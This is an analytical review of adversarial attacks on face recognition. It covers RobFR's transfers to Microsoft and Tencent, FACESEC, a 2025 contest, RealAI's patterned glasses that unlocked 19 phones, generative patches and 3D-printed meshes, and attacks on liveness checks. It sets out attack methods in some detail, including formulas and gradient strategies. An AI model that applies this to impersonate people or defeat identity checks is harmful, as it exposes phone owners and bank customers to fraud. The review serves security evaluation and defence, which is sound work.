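Yang and colleagues then used landmark-guided cutout to make adversarial images on ArcFace, CosFace, FaceNet and SphereFace, and uploaded them to Microsoft's and Tencent's face verification services. Against Microsoft, 76.7% of dodging attacks and 65.0% of impersonation attacks succeeded. The attacks succeeded less often against Tencent, but the researchers still judged its service too unreliable for security-critical uses. They made the images without querying either service, while the 2019 test on Tencent had allowed up to 10,000 queries per image.

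Impersonation was the harder task here, as the paper claims. A change that moves the feature vector away from the original in one model may well do the same in another, but a change that moves it towards one particular person's vector is probably less likely to transfer.

These rates depend on thresholds that few operators would choose. For each service, as for the open models, Yang and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Half of that dataset's test pairs show the same person and half show two different people, so this method gives equal weight to accepting a stranger and rejecting a customer. ArcFace's 99.5% accuracy means 30 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. If half of those mistakes were accepted strangers, the model would accept 15 of 3,000 strangers, or one in 200.

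The best threshold for Microsoft was a score of 0.326 on a scale from 0 to 1. The default is 0.5, according to Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy*. A Microsoft employee gave the same figure in *Azure face recognition standard baseline value* (2021), a month before the final version of RobFR. Microsoft expects one false match in 1,000 at a score of 0.3, one in 10,000 at 0.4 and one in 100,000 at 0.5. At those rates, a threshold of 0.326 would let through about one stranger in 1,800, some 55 times as many as the default. The ratio is approximate because Microsoft's figures are for one version of its model and the paper does not name the version tested.

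At the default setting, probably fewer than 65.0% of the impersonations and more than 76.7% of the dodging attempts would have worked. The exact percentages depend on the scores of the individual images, which the paper does not give. Some products are even stricter. Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID and unlocking high assurance verifications* describes an identity check that lets customers set a threshold between 50 and 100, with 70 as the default. Tencent Cloud now recommends a score of at least 70 out of 100, compared with 51.23 in RobFR, although Tencent may have changed its scale since then.

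### FACESEC and the question of fairness

A benchmark limited to faint changes across the whole image leaves out attacks that someone could carry out in front of a camera. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues tested five face recognition models against both kinds of attack, using faint changes of up to 8 levels as well as patterned glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks with a coarse grid of colours. They added the objects to the photographs digitally. For verification, they set the threshold to accept one stranger in 1,000.

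In their results, which model is safer depends on the type of attack. In one test, the attacker knew neither the target's network nor its training data and tried to dodge recognition in 100 photographs. Faint changes to the photographs succeeded 26% of the time against the VGGFace model and 55% against FaceNet, while patterned glasses succeeded 79% of the time against VGGFace and 54% against FaceNet.

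Tong and colleagues also retrained identification models on photographs with adversarial rectangles placed over part of the face. The retrained VGGFace resisted glasses and stickers fairly well, but masks still fooled it. Masks fooled four of the five retrained models more than 70% of the time. RobFR's adversarially trained models may have the same weakness, since their training covered only faint changes.

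Yang and colleagues replied in an appendix. They accept that stickers are convenient for demonstrations in the physical world, but argue that the result depends on the sticker's position, shape and size in each photograph, which makes it hard to compare models fairly across many poses and expressions. They describe FACESEC as a study of sticker attacks and do not mention that it also tested faint changes, with the same limit of 8 levels as their own transfer tests.

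The fairness argument is reasonable if the aim is to rank models under identical conditions. It is a weaker reason to leave such attacks out, because a real attacker can choose the position and shape that work best. The reversal between VGGFace and FaceNet also means that a fair ranking on faint changes can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model.

### The 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent evidence from a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics. In one track, teams built face recognition models meant to keep working under attack. The organisers used ArcFace to prepare images for 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks, then tested the entries on them.

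The winning entry blurred each photograph slightly and passed it to a FaceNet model. One transfer attack, SI-FGSM, succeeded in only 6.1% of impersonation attempts and 14.0% of dodging attempts. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur, but FaceNet's unusual design may also have helped against images made on ArcFace. No team entered FaceNet without the blur, so the results can't separate the two effects. An attacker who knew about the blur could also include it when calculating the gradient.

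For the same attack method, dodging was easier than impersonation against all of the top three entries, which fits the results on Microsoft's service. Two cruder attacks worked best against the winner. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face stopped recognition 71.1% of the time, and altering the most significant bits of the pixel values did so 81.8% of the time. Both leave obvious marks, so they test a model's tolerance of damaged pictures more than its resistance to a hidden attack.

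The only adversarially trained model came last. This is weak evidence against adversarial training, because the model barely worked on clean photographs either. When its threshold was set so that it accepted strangers and rejected genuine users at the same rate, it made each error 39.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a separate track, entrants built software to detect altered photographs, a defence that RobFR does not test. The best entry missed 0.19% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones, so a service that rejected every flagged photograph would turn away about one honest user in 29.

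Tremoço and colleagues list RobFR among earlier benchmarks but credit it to the wrong authors. They built their own attack software for the contest. RobFR seems to have changed little. Zhu's group promised continuous updates, but in April 2026 ShawnXYang's code page showed a total of 23 recorded changes and no numbered release, and its results table contained only models from the 2021 paper.

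## 2021 to 2026: worn patterns, the phone test and RealAI's business

RobFR left out patterns worn on the face, but members of Zhu's group were working on them in the same years, partly through RealAI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua and sells AI security products. Its best-known test became public in January 2021, when news sites reported that a tester wearing patterned glasses had unlocked 19 Android phones.

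### The phone test

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes the test. The RealAI team took a photograph of the person whose face unlocked the phones and used an algorithm to work out a pattern for the area around the eyes. A tester then wore glasses with the printed pattern and faced each phone.

The team tried 20 phones and unlocked 19 of them, all Android models from the five largest Chinese brands, ranging from cheap phones to a flagship released the month before. The other phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked. The team also got through the face checks of about a dozen apps, including some government and financial ones, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

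The test took 15 minutes, or about 47 seconds per phone if that figure covers all 19 phones. According to 21CTO's *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes*, a second-hand account, every phone had the same person's face on file, so one pair of glasses could have worked on all of them. The 15 minutes probably exclude the time spent computing and printing the pattern. If the team hadn't tuned the pattern on the phones beforehand, this was a transfer attack that worked on products from five companies. But phone brands may buy their face recognition from the same supplier, so the 19 phones may not have used 19 different networks.

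Kang's report does not describe the algorithm, name the Android phones or the apps, or give the number of attempts. A phone reported as unlocked could have opened on the first try or the fifth. The result also depends on who wore the glasses and whom they imitated. In the 2016 eyeglass experiments, success varied widely between pairs of wearer and target, and the phone test may have used only one such pair. Kang also quotes no phone maker.

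Kang also doesn't mention the team trying the same phones with plain glasses or with an ordinary photograph of the owner, and without those comparisons the account can't show that the pattern made the difference. Later tests suggest that the photograph might have been enough for many of the phones. The British consumer group Which? found that a printed photo opened 133 of the 208 phones it had tested since October 2022, or 64%, according to its *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*. The finding was still news in April 2026, the date of *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Phones sold in 2020 were probably no better. An attacker needs a photograph of the owner to make the glasses anyway, and could unlock a phone with this weakness by holding the photograph up to the camera.

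The iPhone result fits this reading, although the test included only one iPhone. An iPhone 11 projects infrared dots onto the face to measure its depth, and a flat printed pattern has the wrong depth for a face. Most Android phones rely on a flat picture from the front camera. Which? also exempts iPhones from its warning, along with recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models.

### Patches built from facial features

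Five months after the phone test, researchers from RealAI, Tsinghua and Ant Financial, the company behind the Alipay payment app, published a method for making patterns that cover part of a face. Its first author, Zihao Xiao, worked at RealAI. Kang's report does not identify the algorithm used for the glasses. It may have been this method, but that is a guess based on the people, the dates and the subject.

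Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, wanted to fool models that they could neither inspect nor query. They first adapted existing transfer attacks, including the group's 2017 momentum method, to patches, which can change a small area of the face by any amount. The adapted attacks had two problems.

Patches transferred much better when the search started from the victim's face than when it started from the attacker's, although both searches had the same objective. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the pixels, the patches at first transferred better and then worse. A higher limit should never hurt an attacker, because every smaller change is still allowed. The most likely explanation is overfitting to the substitute model, the problem that the momentum method was meant to reduce.

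Xiao and colleagues therefore took most of that freedom away. They used a generative model, a network trained on photographs of real people that turns a list of numbers s into a picture of a new face, h(s). The attacked image is then

x = (1 − M) · attacker's photo + M · h(s)

where M is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attack calculates how the distance to the victim's feature vector depends on s, and changes s to shorten it. It never changes a pixel directly. Changing s alters such things as the colour of the eyes or the thickness of the eyebrows, so the patch always looks like a piece of somebody's face.

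This helps because face recognition models differ in their quirks but all have to respond to eyes and eyebrows. A change to the eyebrows that brings the substitute model's vector closer to the victim's will probably do the same in the target model. The 2019 attack also searched a smaller set of numbers, using its coarse grid, but it did so to save queries, whereas the purpose here is to rule out solutions that work on only one model.

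Xiao and colleagues ran the verification tests on 400 pairs of photographs for dodging and 400 for impersonation from each of two collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits. The new patches transferred better than the adapted older attacks, and the gap between the substitute model's response and the target model's narrowed sharply. Most of this evidence is digital, although the team also tried the method on physical objects.

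The more a patch resembles real facial features, the less it depends on a hidden flaw in the network. Someone wearing a convincing imitation of another person's eyes and eyebrows is partly in disguise, and a human guard might hesitate too. This attack is harder to remove through training than faint noise, because a model needs the eyes to recognise people.

### From flat patches to printed shapes

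Flat patches work poorly against cameras that measure depth or infrared light, where paper looks nothing like skin. The group's next methods took the shape of the face into account. Face3DAdv (2022) used a three-dimensional face model to fit patches to the head more naturally. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the flat patch with a raised, coloured, 3D-printable piece that covers part of the face.

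Graphics software represents such a piece as a mesh: a set of points in space, a colour for each point, and a list of triangles that join the points into a surface. A face has thousands of points. When an attack moves each of them independently, it tends to overfit, just as the unrestricted patches had, and it can also produce surfaces that cut through themselves. So Yang and colleagues used a statistical model of human faces, built from an average face and a set of typical ways in which faces differ from it:

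shape = average shape + B₁α + B₂β

colour = average colour + B₃τ

Here α holds 80 numbers for the shape of the person's face, β holds 64 for the expression and τ holds 80 for the colouring. B₁, B₂ and B₃ are fixed tables that convert these numbers into positions and colours. The search adjusts 224 numbers in total, and any result will look roughly like a human face.

The attack starts from the victim's values for all 224 numbers, combined with the attacker's pose and lighting so that the piece fits the attacker's head. At each step, software draws the chosen region of the mesh onto a photograph of the attacker and passes the result to a substitute model. The attack then adjusts the three sets of numbers, α, β and τ, in turn to raise the cosine similarity with the victim. It can compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each set because every stage, including the drawing,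 is differentiable.

None of the seven earlier physical attacks compared in the paper had been tested on both commercial recognition and commercial liveness detection, and only Face3DAdv had been tested on commercial liveness detection at all. Earlier teams ran 3 to 30 physical tests each, while Yang and colleagues ran 50. They attacked recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, and four liveness services: FaceID, SenseID, Tencent's and Aliyun's. They also unlocked two popular phones and opened two automated access control systems, and the four devices used several kinds of sensor.

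This is much better evidence about deployed systems than the 2021 phone test, since the researchers published the design and tested recognition and the liveness check together. But it covers only two phones and two door systems, and it leaves some doubt about what the adversarial search contributes. Yang and colleagues note that earlier research had found that high-quality masks of a person can fool liveness detection, and their own search begins with a copy of the victim's features. If the finished piece works only slightly better than a plain copy, software that looks for adversarial patterns will help defenders less than a better way of spotting things stuck to a face.

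In the author list, Zhu and Dong both have RealAI and Tsinghua affiliations. In the 2021 patch paper, Dong had both but Zhu had only Tsinghua.

### How much does liveness detection stop?

Researchers usually attack the matcher alone, and Yang's result is an exception. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers for laboratory tests and only four for tests on complete products. An attack that does well in the laboratory may never reach the matcher in a real system.

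*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) makes this objection. Pasting an adversarial pattern onto a face often leaves traces that a liveness model recognises as fake, so the system discards the image before comparing any faces. By this argument, many published success rates overstate the danger because they count images that a complete system would have discarded.

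To get round this problem, the same paper describes an attack on both models at once. The attacker uses one substitute for the matcher and another for the liveness check, and combines their gradients. Simply adding the gradients works poorly because one tends to dominate, so the method rebalances them at every step. To fool the liveness model, it makes the image more like live photographs in general, because aiming at a single live photograph would fit the image too closely to it. To fool the matcher, it brings the image's features closer to those of the victim's image, both at several layers inside the network and in the final feature vector.

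In the paper's experiments, this method beat earlier attacks on the combined system. It is only a partial reply, though, because it makes small changes to a picture that a camera has already taken, and so tests two pieces of software that judge an ordinary image. A depth sensor or an infrared camera gives the system information that changing the image cannot alter. Yang's printed piece targeted the sensors themselves with its realistic shape and did not use a liveness model's gradients.

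Neither method is cheap. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have judged threats by the wrong standard, favoring changes that nobody can see. The team, some of whom worked at Ping An Technology, a Chinese financial technology company, surveyed people's views of the threat. People ranked visible but easy attacks as more dangerous to commercial systems than imperceptible ones. Invisibility gains an attacker little against an unattended phone, because nobody is there to notice the attack.

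Their own attack presents a printed photograph of the victim under coloured light. It got past the liveness model more than 96% of the time and through the whole pipeline 88% of the time, so about nine in ten of the photographs that passed as live also passed as the victim. An attacker who can do this has little reason to print a three-dimensional face. The phones in the Which? results opened for a photograph even without special lighting. The objection about liveness detection is therefore weak for cheap phones, because their liveness checks are often weak. It is stronger for systems with depth or infrared sensors, where the best evidence against it comes from the few devices that Yang and colleagues opened.

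In papers from 2024 and 2025, Zhu's group also proposed a defence in which the system moves its camera and views the face again from another position before deciding. An attacker's pattern has to keep working from each new angle, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which angles the system will use. A phone could get a similar effect by asking its user to turn their head. However, a payment terminal that needs several views will be slower than one that needs a single picture. A shaped piece like Yang's should also work better than a flat patch when the angle changes, so it would be a demanding test for this kind of defence.

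### What RealAI sells

RealAI began in July 2018 with the backing of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), from the Chinese investment news site ChinaVenture (投中网). Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, reported the institute's founding that same month, with the computer scientist Zhang Bo as its head. The company's documented ties to Zhu's group are the institute's backing, the joint paper of 2021, and the affiliations of Dong and Zhu in 2023. An affiliation does not show what position Zhu holds, or whether Zhu owns shares or had any part in the phone test.

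The company's early products were close to the group's research. Craft's company database entry, *RealAI*, lists security testing for AI systems, an "AI firewall" and detection of fake content, along with software for financial risk and for managing industrial equipment. It gives the company's value as 2 billion yuan in July 2021, six months after the phone test.

Since then RealAI has moved towards generated content and large language models. In April 2024 it raised money from investors including a Beijing government-backed AI fund. *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (Notrice, 2024) described two product lines, one for securing large models and one for detecting AI-generated content. A few months later, the company released RealBelieve for public testing. According to TMTPOST's *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*,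 RealBelieve checks whether faces in a video stream are genuine and warns users about generated material as they browse. RealAI has also published RealSafe-R1-7B, a language model tuned for safety (Hugging Face, *RealAI*).

RealAI's size is hard to judge from the publicity. Notrice reports more than 300 client organisations, including ministries and banks, while TMTPOST quotes the chief executive, Tian Tian, as claiming more than 100 clients at about the same time. The two figures may count different things.

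In July 2026, RealAI completed a Series B round worth several hundred million yuan. The investors included a fund belonging to the state-owned China Merchants Group and a Tsinghua alumni seed fund. According to 投中网, the money is mainly for developing secure large-model systems and bringing them into companies' critical operations. The stated plans do not include face recognition, so the work that made RealAI known is now probably a small part of its business.

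In 2021, however, RealAI had a direct interest in the result of the phone test, because a company that sells security testing gains customers when people learn that their systems are insecure. After the news, RealAI advised adding modules that check for adversarial examples during authentication, and its AI firewall sounds like one. Without a test using an ordinary photograph, a phone maker could not tell whether it needed such a module or a better camera.

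The demonstration still had public value because it warned phone owners and banks about a weakness that most phones tested by Which? still had years later. But owners who read the news could not find out whether their own phone was affected, whereas Which? flags failing phones in its reviews. RealAI did have a reason for withholding the algorithm, and warned that attacks would become much easier if a hacker released a similar one. Xiao and colleagues still published the steps of their own patch method that June, which gave attackers some help but also let other researchers test the method and build defences against it.
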